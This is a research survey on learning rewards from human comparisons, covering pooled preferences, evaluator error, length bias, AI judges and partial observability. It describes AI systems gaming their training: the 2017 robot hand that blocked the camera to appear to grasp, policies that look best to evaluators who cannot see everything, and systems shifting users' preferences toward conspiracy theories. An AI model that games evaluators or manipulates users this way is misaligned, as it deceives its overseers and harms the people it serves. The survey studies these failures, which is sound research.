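Reward models have had mixed results on creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team and the research group M-A-P, tested them on 1,800 pairs of texts that were similar in length and free of obvious errors. Four standard reward models, which output a single score, picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, barely better than chance. That average is unreliable because two of the four have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error, and one was built to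 judge mathematics. Three other models wrote out their reasoning before choosing. The best reached 81.8% in English, but the other two scored only 57% and 63%.

The test also measures whether a reward model has learned the criterion in a shared scoring guide, which is narrower than taste. The annotators trained for eight hours on the guide, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least two out of three annotators agreed, so the criterion was fairly clear.

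In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) used the votes of Reddit users instead. After training on 43,827 pairs of stories, their reward models predicted which of two new stories had received more votes 78% of the time. Here, reasoning before the verdict lowered accuracy to 72%, so it does not always help. The researchers then had AI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and showed readers the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. Readers chose the highest-scoring story only 57% of the time, and the lowest-scoring one 41% of the time. The reward model may have been less accurate on AI-written stories, or it may have learned what is popular with a crowd, which is a weaker guide to what any one reader will like.

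Other matters of taste look similar. A study of AI-written jokes, *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), cites agreement of about 0.49 on puns, on a scale like the one above, and suggests treating each label as a sample from a range of opinions. AI judges have the same problem, because they too must interpret the question. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), every post-trained judge model failed a basic competence check when asked which story was "more creative", although the models they were trained from passed.

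### What pooled comparisons add up to

Developers usually fit one reward to everyone's pooled answers. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) points out that this treats disagreement between evaluators as noise around a single true reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what the fitting does when that assumption is false. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an evaluator's answer but is not an input to the reward model, such as the evaluator's identity, the instructions they received, or a passing mood.

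With hidden context, the learned reward provably ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an option wins against the others. The name comes from an old voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all the options, and a reward model that can give any option any score, conditions that real training only approximates.

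Ranking options by learned reward is the same as ranking them by how often they win. The loss is lowest only when each option's predicted wins, summed over all its rivals, equal its actual wins. Under the choice formula, an option with a higher learned reward always has more predicted wins.

A count of wins ignores how much each win matters. Suppose 60% of evaluators value option X at 1 and option Y at 0.9, while 40% value X at −10 and Y at 0. The average value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4 for X, and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.54 for Y. By average benefit Y is far better. What the reward model learns depends on how people make errors:

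| How evaluators choose | Share of comparisons X wins | Option with the higher learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the option they value more | 60% | X, by 0.41 |
| The same, but one answer in ten is random | 59% | X, by 0.36 |
| By the choice formula with β = 1 | 31.5% | Y, by 0.78 |

In the last row, the majority hardly care, so they choose X only 52.5% of the time, while the minority almost never choose it, so X wins about 0.6 × 52.5% = 31.5% of comparisons. The majority's errors give information about strength of feeling because people make more of them when they care less, which isn't true of errors that are equally likely on every question. Raising β makes the informative errors rarer, and X overtakes Y at a β of about 16, when the majority choose X five times out of six. More consistent evaluators can therefore produce a worse result, judged by average benefit. Even at β = 1, the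 learned gap of 0.78 is much smaller than the true average gap of 3.94.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar, realistic example. A company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. A minority badly need that information, but the chatbot learns to leave it out.

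Reward learning can fail even when a majority prefers the option with the highest average value. In another example from the same paper, option A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average value and beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons. But B wins 40% of comparisons with A and 90% with C, so its average win rate is 65% to A's 60%, and it gets the highest learned reward. Without C, A would come first. The learned order of two options can therefore depend on which other options evaluators compared them with.

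Pooling still produces a ranking that agrees with average benefit if people's values scatter around the average in the same way for every option. This is roughly true when evaluators share a criterion and make unsystematic errors. The ranking can be wrong when there are options such as X, which some people like a little and others hate.

In general, no fitting procedure can determine from comparisons alone which option has the higher average value. Suppose everyone values A at 0. In one population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so B is worth 1 on average. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so B is worth −1 on average. If people always choose what they value more, A and B each win half the comparisons in both populations, so the data can't distinguish the two populations.

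### Preferences that go in circles

Pooled preferences can also fail to form a ranking. Suppose one evaluator ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each evaluator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. One person can produce the same cycle by judging responses on three criteria and choosing whichever is better on at least two.

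*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can match the majority's choice on every pair only if the majority's preferences contain no such circles. A reward is a number, and three numbers can't each be larger than the next all the way round. In the example, every response wins half its comparisons on average, so fitting a reward model gives all three the same reward. That is a reasonable compromise between the three evaluators, but the learned reward would be the same if none of them cared which response they got.

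### Targets the system can change

People's preferences also change, partly because of the systems they use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to allow for this. In this model, a person's cognitive state includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and they may judge the same behaviour differently in different states. The system's actions can change the person's state. If no policy is best by the standards of every state the person could reach, it isn't obvious what the system should do.

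In their main example, a system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want them and gives the first one a reward of −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he gives each later one a reward of 100. If the system maximises the sum of the rewards Bob gives at each step, it will show him conspiracy theories in any run of three steps or more.

One response is to keep the reward fixed from the start, so that the system gains nothing by changing Bob's mind, but this can fail too. If Bob was already a believer when the system learned his preferences, it will keep him one and pull him back if he starts to doubt. The system may even have a reason to change a person's preferences away from the ones it is serving. Suppose Derek wants to become a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there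 even though he is unhappy.

Judging everything by the person's final state avoids locking in old preferences, but it allows any manipulation that leaves the person satisfied. Carroll and colleagues say standard RLHF for language models resembles this case, because evaluators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. The resemblance is loose, since a paid evaluator usually compares two responses and moves on. Training on users' own ratings over long conversations would be closer to Bob's situation.

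The researchers compared eight objectives, and each led to unwanted influence in some example or made the system too cautious to be useful. Looking only one step ahead removes slow manipulation but still rewards clickbait, which scores well immediately and loses the user's trust later. Another objective allows only policies that every reachable version of the person would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing, but for Bob the only such policy is to do nothing. A tutor or a therapy chatbot is useful because it changes people, so a ban on influence would rule out much of what people want from these systems.

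Some evidence suggests that chatbots shift what people want. In an experiment reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for this in future. They made that choice straight after the conversation, so the effect may have been brief. The researchers then ran a month-long study with OpenAI to look for lasting changes.

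Other preferences seem stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people their own descriptions, written about 22 months earlier, of how an AI should behave, and 488 (92%) agreed that these still represented their preferences. Seeing their old answer may have encouraged people to stand by it, and a general wish for an honest or polite assistant could well persist while their specific requests change. Still, the result suggests that a target stated in general terms may be more stable than a person's day-to-day choices.

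### Ways of handling disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to learn a distribution of rewards for each response instead of one number. Their model outputs, for instance, an average and a spread, both fitted to the comparisons. A wide spread is a sign that people or criteria disagree about the response. In the helpful-and-harmless experiment, the text explained 89% of the variation in reward for a model trained on helpfulness alone, 77% for harmlessness alone and 53% for the mixture, so the method detected the conflict without the conflict being labelled in the data.

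A cautious developer can then score each response by the low end of its distribution. With one version of the method, the reward model scored the harmful response higher in 13.4% of pairs, compared with 25.1% under standard training, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement depended on using the low end, because when responses were scored by their average instead, the same model scored the harmful one higher in 32.1% of pairs, which is worse than standard training. Using the low end is a poor fit where a wide spread is normal, because a bold short story that half its readers love would lose to a dull one.

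*MixDPO* (2026) addresses strength of preference more directly. It aims to stop many weak preferences from outweighing a few strong ones by adapting direct preference optimisation so that choice sharpness varies. This uses the same information that made the β = 1 row of the table correct. The method depends on people choosing less consistently when they care less, so it can't help if everyone always picks the option they value more.

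Training a separate reward model for each person avoids much of the need to combine preferences. In the 60/40 example, a system that gave X to the majority and Y to the minority would give everyone their first choice. But asking each person for enough comparisons to train their own model would be impractical. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes methods that assume people differ along only a few dimensions and use a handful of answers to place each person on them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that one of these methods, PAL, resembles the models political scientists use to place voters on a political map.

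Tests of these methods often show only that they predict people's choices, not that a trained system serves people better. Variational preference learning, for example, infers a person's type from their comparisons. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) reports that the method's experiments on adapting a policy to a person used simulated control tasks, while its language experiments tested only the reward model. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a good average score can hide poor results for some groups, and that models of groups may reinforce stereotypes. Separate models also don't help when people must share one outcome, such as how a robot behaves in a shared kitchen, because somebody still has to choose a rule for combining the models.

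Voting theory has such rules, and Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that some need only the win rates that comparisons already provide. One of these, Copeland's rule, ranks each option by how many rivals it beats in a majority of comparisons minus how many it loses to. It puts A first in the example with A, B and C, whereas the Borda count chose B. But Copeland's rule still chooses X in the 60/40 example if people always pick what they value more, because it counts only majorities. Rules of this kind can also reward dishonesty. Under the Borda count, for example, an evaluator can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

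Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, gives up the single score and trains a policy whose responses win at least half their comparisons against those of any other policy. For the circle of A, B and C, the solution is to give each response a third of the time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares methods by their distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best policy's average benefit to the trained policy's. Nash learning guarantees a distortion of roughly β/2, the lowest any method can guarantee from comparisons alone. RLHF does worse, and its distortion can be unbounded if the pairs for comparison are not drawn independently. The lowest achievable distortion rises with β because, as in the 60/40 example, sharper choices reveal less about strength of feeling.

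Finally, developers can write the criteria down and ask evaluators to apply them, as OpenAI did for summaries. Others can then read the criteria and dispute them. People may still disagree, because somebody has to choose the criteria and evaluators may interpret a word such as "creative" differently. A developer who wants one reward for good short stories has to choose between the lay reader's criterion and the expert's. The alternative is to train for both and let the user pick.

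### Are preferences the right target at all?

All of these methods treat people's preferences as the target and try to measure or combine them better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects that starting point, although it also sets out the arguments for it.

The first argument is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944. If a person's preferences obey a few rules of consistency, such as being able to rank any two options and never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, then a reward function that gives each outcome one number can represent them completely. A second theorem, by Harsanyi, extends this to groups. If every person and the AI system obey those rules and hold the same beliefs, and the system prefers one option to another whenever everybody does, then the system must maximise a weighted sum of everyone's numbers.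 Harsanyi argued for equal weights, because someone who didn't know which person they would be should count every life equally.

Preferences also have practical attractions. A reward function is compact and, unlike a list of past choices, gives guidance in new situations. And a system that follows people's preferences lets them, rather than a developer, decide what is good for them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that real preferences break the rules of consistency, and that this isn't always a mistake. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure life in a country without political freedom. They may find neither option better and yet not regard them as equal. If the options were equal, adding a small bonus to one would make it the better choice, but here it might not. In a comparison the person must still pick one, and the reward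 model represents their hesitation as a small difference in reward.

They also argue that preferences result from people's values and reasons but reveal little about those reasons. An evaluator might choose the shorter of two answers because the longer one was padded, or because it was late in the day. The recorded choice is the same in both cases, but only the first reason is a guide to what other people want. What people would enjoy can also differ from what they think is right. Even if most users said they would like a chatbot to reproduce copyrighted stories, that wouldn't settle whether it should. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system judged only by how well it satisfies preferences could succeed by shaping what people want.

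Harsanyi's theorem gives less support to current practice than it might seem to. Even if the goal is a weighted sum of everyone's benefit, pooling people's comparisons will not recover it, because the pooled results can be the same for two populations whose average benefits rank the options in opposite orders.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider learned rewards appropriate for limited tasks, such as planning a trip or helping with maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade one good thing against another. They also think the standard account of RLHF misdescribes it, because evaluators of robots and chatbots mostly answer questions such as how well the robot did its job or how well a response followed instructions. If so, the target to learn is the standard the evaluators are applying, and their answers are evidence about it.

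For a general assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant, which respects a person's values, admits when a choice is hard and refuses to help with harm. This fits the successes with robots and summaries, since most of those evaluators were applying a standard they had been given. It helps less with a system that advises one person for years. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Whether the target is Alice's preferences or the ideal of a good assistant, someone still has to decide which request should count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave society to decide what a good assistant would do. Until it does, evaluators who compare the two possible replies to Alice will each apply their own standard.

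## Random and systematic errors in human judgement

Even when the target is clear, evaluators sometimes pick the worse of two responses. The harm to the learned reward depends on how often they do so, and even more on whether their mistakes favour the same kind of response. A *random error* is unrelated to the responses' properties, as when an evaluator presses the wrong key. A *systematic error* consistently favours one kind of response, such as the longer one.

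Suppose that 90% of considered judgements favour response A over response B, and that slips reverse one answer in ten. A keeps 90% of the answers that favoured it and gains 10% of those that favoured B, so it still wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of comparisons. The preferred response also stays ahead in every other pair, because a flip rate of e turns a true share p into e + (1 − 2e) × p, which rises with p as long as e is below one half. The gap in learned reward between A and B shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.5, but a developer who knows the flip rate can correct for that. The 10% allowance in the 2017 robot experiments was a correction of this kind, and it amounts to a flip rate of 5% because someone who answers at random is still right half the time.

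Random errors increase the number of comparisons needed. When opinion is almost evenly split, a flip rate of e multiplies the majority's lead by 1 − 2e, so reaching the same certainty takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

Now suppose that evaluators are biased toward long answers. Judging on merit alone, 60% of them would prefer a short, accurate answer to a padded one, a difference in return of 0.41 at β = 1. If length adds 0.8 to the apparent return of the padded answer, evaluators choose the short one only 40% of the time. After 100 comparisons the developer knows this share to within about 5 percentage points, and after 10,000 to within half a point. The extra data makes the developer more certain of the wrong ranking, and the reward model learns the bias toward length more precisely.

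Some errors are random in direction but more common on certain pairs. *Residual Reward Models* distinguishes a stochastic evaluator, who errs mainly on close calls, from a mistaken one, who errs on easy and hard pairs alike. The choice formula accounts for errors on close calls, and the 10% allowance covers errors on easy pairs.

### What agreement between evaluators measures

Developers rarely know the correct answer to a comparison, so they usually report how often two people gave the same answer. The table lists agreement rates from the language-model experiments described earlier and from *TaP* (2025), which checked AI-made comparisons against human ones on 300 samples.

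| Task | Who was compared with whom | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four continuations, judged for sentiment (Ziegler and colleagues) | Contractors with each other | 38% |
| | Researchers with contractors | 44% |
| Best of four summaries (Ziegler and colleagues) | Contractors with each other | 46% |
| | Researchers with contractors | 38% |
| Better of two summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Contractors with each other | 72% |
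| | Contractors with researchers | 77% |
| | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Responses to instructions (Ouyang and colleagues) | Contractors who supplied training data, with each other | 73% |
| | Contractors who supplied none, with each other | 77% |
| Responses in *TaP* | People with each other | nearly 80% |

Guessing would produce 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two. Agreement rates also depend on how different the options are. In the summary experiments, the hardest pairs were two summaries by the same trained policy. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient contractors on these pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest pairs. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time when they discussed a comparison first. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can also lead people to adopt one person's opinion.

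Newer datasets often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports 0.890 for its own data. Its developers recruited specialists for technical and foreign-language questions, which may well have increased agreement. But they also removed outlying answers and the samples on which people disagreed most, which raises kappa however good or bad the evaluators are.

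These figures measure how often evaluators agree, not how often they are correct. If two evaluators are each right 84% of the time and err independently, they agree in 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of comparisons. They would agree just as often if each were wrong 84% of the time, also independently. If both always choose the longer answer, they agree on every comparison but are wrong whenever the shorter answer is better.

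Taking a majority vote is a rough test of whether errors are independent. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority answer of three contractors agreed with the researchers' answer 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single contractor. If everyone, including the researchers, were right 83% of the time and erred independently, agreement would rise from 72% to 78%. The contractors' errors therefore seem to have been largely independent. The test can't detect mistakes that contractors and researchers share.

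Hiring experts is the obvious remedy when evaluators don't know enough. The MultiPref dataset allows a direct comparison between experts and crowd workers, because two of each judged every one of its 10,461 pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found large disagreement between the two groups on individual pairs, but replacing one group's answers with the other's did not change the ranking of the dataset's six AI models. Disagreements can cancel out when hundreds of answers are averaged to rank models. A reward model has to learn from the individual pairs, so the stable ranking is little evidence of which group's answers would train it better.

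Experts also disagree with each other for reasons that more expertise won't remove. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) argues that clinicians disagree over answers to mental-health questions because they have different clinical philosophies. Averaging their judgements produces a compromise that none of them holds.

### When evaluators disagree with themselves

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one person had judged the same exchange more than once, using scores from 0 to 100 instead of comparisons. One annotator in the PRISM dataset scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 of them there was nothing in the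 content to have an opinion about. Most of the others involved contested topics, such as whether Kanye West is a good role model, where a neutral answer can seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, their ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

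Averaging over people would cancel out these inconsistencies if they were random, but the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Part of this difference could come from the scale itself, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether leaving them out would produce a better reward model. For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out low-confidence answers or the contractors with poor agreement didn't make the reward model more accurate, and often made it worse.

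Repeating questions won't reveal that an evaluator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers meant "easy to act on", because the evaluator will answer consistently.

### Length, formatting and tone

People choose longer answers somewhat more often than shorter ones. The effect was modest in the human choices analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), where length, sentiment and politeness each had little influence on their own. Some of the preference for longer answers is probably justified, because a longer answer often covers more. It is a bias only when people choose a longer answer whose content is no better.

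Models trained on such choices are more biased than the people who made them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges preferred the more structured response, such as one with lists, in 89.5% of cases and the more verbose one in 60.1%. It traces these preferences to the training data, where these features appeared at different rates in the responses people chose and those they rejected. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that training strongly amplifies a slight human preference for longer responses. This is probably because a reward model can detect length much more easily than accuracy, so it relies on length wherever the two usually go together.

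People don't always prefer the longer answer, however. *BiasReducer* (2026) assembles a test from votes on Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. The test keeps only cases in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and at least as heavily formatted. It measures whether a reward model can tell when people preferred the plainer answer, but it can't show how common such cases are because it contains no others.

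The influence of a confident tone is harder to isolate, because people who know an answer usually also sound sure of it. *compar:IA* (2026), on a chatbot comparison site run by the French government, warns that some visitors may not read both answers carefully and may judge them by length, tone or formatting. This risk is plausible, but the paper does not measure it. Researchers have built tests of how tone affects AI judges, in which they can reword an answer while keeping its content fixed. JudgeBiasBench, which *BiasReducer* also uses, covers assertive wording and appeals to authority as well as length.

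Developers can reduce these biases by telling evaluators what to look for. The instructions for the summary experiments listed six qualities in order of importance, starting with whether the summary captured the essence of the post. Another was whether it was "short and to-the-point", which made padding a fault. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators were told to judge substance, and they mentioned style in only 5.9% of their written reasons. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because someone swayed by length may sincerely write that the longer answer was more complete.

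Another remedy is to correct for length statistically. *BA-DPO* (2026) adds a term for each annotator's bias toward a chosen feature, such as length, so that the policy doesn't have to fit that bias as if it were quality. The correction covers only the features a developer specifies, and in the paper's experiments, correcting for length left a second bias in place.

Correcting a reward model's bias towards long answers can also go too far. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites tests of two methods that weakened the link between length and learned reward. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on questions where people wanted the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can be short or wordy and still be correct. One older model rewarded wordiness, while some state-of-the-art models made the opposite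 systematic error and penalised it.

### Order, fatigue and the evaluator's state

An evaluator who can't decide may tend to pick whichever response is on the left. If each response appears on the left half the time, both benefit equally from this tendency, and the systematic error becomes a random one. *compar:IA* notes that the opening of an answer can also have too much influence on the verdict. This error can't be balanced out in the same way, because a reader always reads the opening first.

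Evaluators' standards may also drift over weeks of work. Ziegler and colleagues found that scores from 1 to 10 drifted as people adjusted to the changing policy's output, which was one reason to have people choose among outputs instead. To watch for drift, Stiennon and colleagues included in most batches some comparisons between a summary by the imitation-trained model and one by a person. The share that each side won stayed about constant. This suggests that the standards of one closely supervised team held steady, but the check would miss tiredness that builds up during each shift and is gone the next morning.

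Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, worry that evaluators under sustained strain might come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support over answers that move sooner towards practical help. Large companies often hire contractors through a few vendors, and some of the work involves reading about violence, abuse or suicide. These shared working conditions could push many evaluators' choices the same way.

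Suppose a fraction f of comparisons comes from people under strain, and the strain raises the chance that they choose the more validating answer by δ. The overall share of votes for that answer then rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and the learned reward is 0.12 higher for the validating answer than for the other. Training can magnify this difference. An optimisation strength of η = 10 would multiply the odds of producing the validating answer instead of the other by about 3.3.

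Using many evaluators doesn't reduce the shift, even if they all work independently. If colleagues' errors are also correlated, the data contains less information than it seems to. In the paper's example, 1,000 evaluators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and together provide about as much information as 48 independent people. This correlation makes estimates less certain but doesn't change the shift of f × δ.

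These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, five predictions and a method for testing them, but no data from evaluators. Evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that the strain carries over into comparisons of chatbot answers. The most direct prediction is that evaluators' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing material, and testing it would require companies' private records. Their planned pilot study would compare three versions of one public model on 200 prompts to test whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable. Even a positive result wouldn't show that the evaluators' psychological state caused the style.

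Testing a reward model on held-out answers from the same workforce wouldn't reveal the problem either, because strain would have shifted those answers too.

### Simulated evaluators and real ones

Robotics researchers often replace people with programs that read the true reward, because human answers are slow to collect. A program that always picks the better clip is unrealistic, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith et al., 2021) defines several imperfect ones.

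| Simulated evaluator | Rule | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Follows the choice formula with β = 1 | Random, mostly on close pairs |
| Mistaken | Picks the better clip, then reverses 10% of its answers | Random, on all pairs alike |
| Short-sighted | Multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step that remains in the clip | Systematic, towards how a clip ends |
| Skipping | Gives no answer when neither clip earns enough reward | None, but fewer answers |
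| Equal | Calls a tie when the two returns are close | None, but less detail |

The short-sighted evaluator counts a reward ten steps before the end of a clip at only 35% of its value. This bias may do less harm than it seems to, because programs cut clips at arbitrary points. The same movement comes early in some clips and late in others, so the bias should partly average out.

*DAPPER* (2025) tested whether people find similar pairs harder to judge. Five participants watched 105 pairs of videos of a simulated four-legged robot and chose the one whose body height and tilt were closer to a reference video. They could also answer "Can't decide", and did so for about 60% of the most similar pairs. Once the pairs differed enough, everyone could decide. When participants did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time even on the most similar pairs, and always right on clearly different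 ones. The test was small and easy, with only five people and two visible features, but the results resemble the random and equal evaluators much more than the mistaken one.

The evidence also supports letting people decline to choose. A forced choice between near-identical clips is often a guess, and training gives that guess the same weight as an easy decision. In *B-Pref*, evaluators that could skip a comparison or call a tie were more useful on hard tasks, such as four-legged walking, than one that always named the better clip. Ties are common when people can record them, and make up 26% of the answers in *ResponseRank*'s version of MultiPref. Allowing skips and ties does not correct a bias in judgements that evaluators feel sure of.

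Other studies have compared real answers with those of a program that follows the true reward:

- In *MENTOR* (2024), the two differed in 10% to 20% of cases, and robots learned about equally well from both.
- In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained on human answers scored 75.5 on average, against 78.6 with the program. Most of the loss came from one two-legged robot, whose scores fell to 90.8 and 59.4 on two datasets, from 108.1 and 66.3.
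- In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human answers contradicted the true reward in 60% and 55% of cases on two datasets of a robot hand handling a pen.

People's answers on the pen task contradicted the reward 60% of the time, while pure guessing would contradict it only about half the time. This suggests that people were consistently judging something else, such as how smooth the movement looked, although the last paper calls their answers exceptionally noisy.

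A person sometimes judges better than the program. *Preference Transformer* (2023) used answers from its own authors, who knew the tasks well, and found that they often disagreed with the program on every task. In one maze, the person could see that a robot was heading the right way, while the program only added up the rewards within the clip. Longer clips can reduce this disagreement because they show more of what a movement leads to. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) concludes that researchers should not treat human and simulated answers as interchangeable.

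The simulated error rates may also be too low. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites disagreement of about 25% between human evaluators. If their errors are independent, each is wrong about 15% of the time, compared with 10% for the mistaken evaluator. People's errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) models evaluators who err when two clips look alike or when an important detail, such as a small ball, is hard to see. Methods that filter out randomly flipped preferences often miss these errors, because the errors follow a pattern that the reward model can learn.

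When people misunderstand the task, better instructions can remove errors that averaging their judgements would not. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) tested this with crowd workers who judged how well a simulated car made a left turn. One group saw only a description of the task. A second group also saw five examples with an expert's reasoning. A third group saw the same material as the second, but the researchers discarded answers from workers who did badly on questions the experts had already answered. Each addition raised agreement with the experts, which reached 98%. The experts were the researchers, so this figure shows that the workers had learned the researchers' standard.

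### AI judges as substitutes

AI judges don't get tired or bored, and they agree with each other more than people do. In *TaP*, different language models gave the same answer more than 90% of the time. They agreed with people about 80% of the time (90% in the best case), roughly as often as people agreed with each other. An AI judge could therefore replace a typical human evaluator on these samples without adding much disagreement. But AI judges, like people, can agree because they make the same mistakes.

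Stronger judges make fewer errors when the answer is visible. Li and colleagues asked three sizes of the open vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, to compare images from two simulated tasks.

| Task | Wrong answers, smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a pole upright on a cart | 46% | 7% | 1% |
| Moving a football into a goal with a robot arm | 46% | 36% | 30% |

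In the first task, a judge only has to compare the angles of two poles. In the second, it has to judge distances in three dimensions, and the goal sometimes hides the ball. Newer models may do better, but the mistakes here clustered on pairs of similar images, as they did for the people in *DAPPER*. Even a judge that never tires can therefore have trouble with the pairs that people find hard.

Replacing people with one AI judge also makes its biases systematic. One person's dislike of bullet points has little effect on the combined judgements of a team of forty, but if the only judge likes them, that bias affects every comparison. The preference for structured text reported in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* shows that this is a real risk. Using several AI models helps only if their biases differ, and those of models that learned from similar human choices may not.

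A bias could spread from one model to another whose developers never hired the evaluators who introduced it. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for training Tulu 3, the public model that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to test in their pilot. If GPT-4o had learned from its evaluators to favour emotional validation, Tulu 3 could have learned the same preference from GPT-4o's ratings.

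## When people judge what they cannot fully see or check

In 2017 OpenAI used people's comparisons of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. The policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Evaluators approved of these clips, so training reinforced the behavior. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

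The evaluators had answered sensibly, given what the video showed. More evaluators would not have helped, because anyone watching from that camera would have had much the same impression. Unlike a general liking for long answers, this error did little harm until the policy found a position that produced it. Training that rewards approval tends to find such positions, since they are often easier to reach than the real goal.

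*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) separates two problems that can cause errors like this. An evaluator may not see everything that happened, as with the hand, or may see everything but be unable to judge it, as when a non-mathematician reads an attempted proof. The white lines worked because they gave evaluators the depth information they lacked. A clearer copy of the proof would not help its reader, who needs time, training or assistance.

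When an AI agent carries out a long task, the person judging it may be unable to see all of its work or to check it. Someone who asks an agent to repair a program may see only its final message, and the full log may be thousands of lines long.

### How training comes to reward appearances

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when evaluators see only part of the behaviour. In its model, the policy has access to everything, while the evaluator gets only an observation, such as a video or a log. The evaluator forms a belief that assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced the observation. The *apparent return* is the average return under that belief. Evaluators choose by the usual choice formula, with apparent returns in place of true ones.

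The developer fits the reward model as if evaluators had seen everything. If the same events always produce the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons the learned reward ranks behaviour by its apparent return. Training on this reward therefore produces the policy that looks best to the evaluators.

Under this model's favorable assumptions, evaluators know what they want, average correctly over the possibilities, and make only the random errors that the choice formula allows. Lang and colleagues expect real evaluators to do at least as badly. The limited view does no harm in the unrealistic case where an evaluator knows exactly which policy is running and reasons perfectly about it, because that evaluator would be right on average even without watching.

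Two quantities describe how far appearances are from the truth. The *overestimation error* of a run is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which the true return exceeds the apparent one, or zero. Averaged over everything a policy does, they satisfy

apparent return − true return = overestimation error − underestimation error

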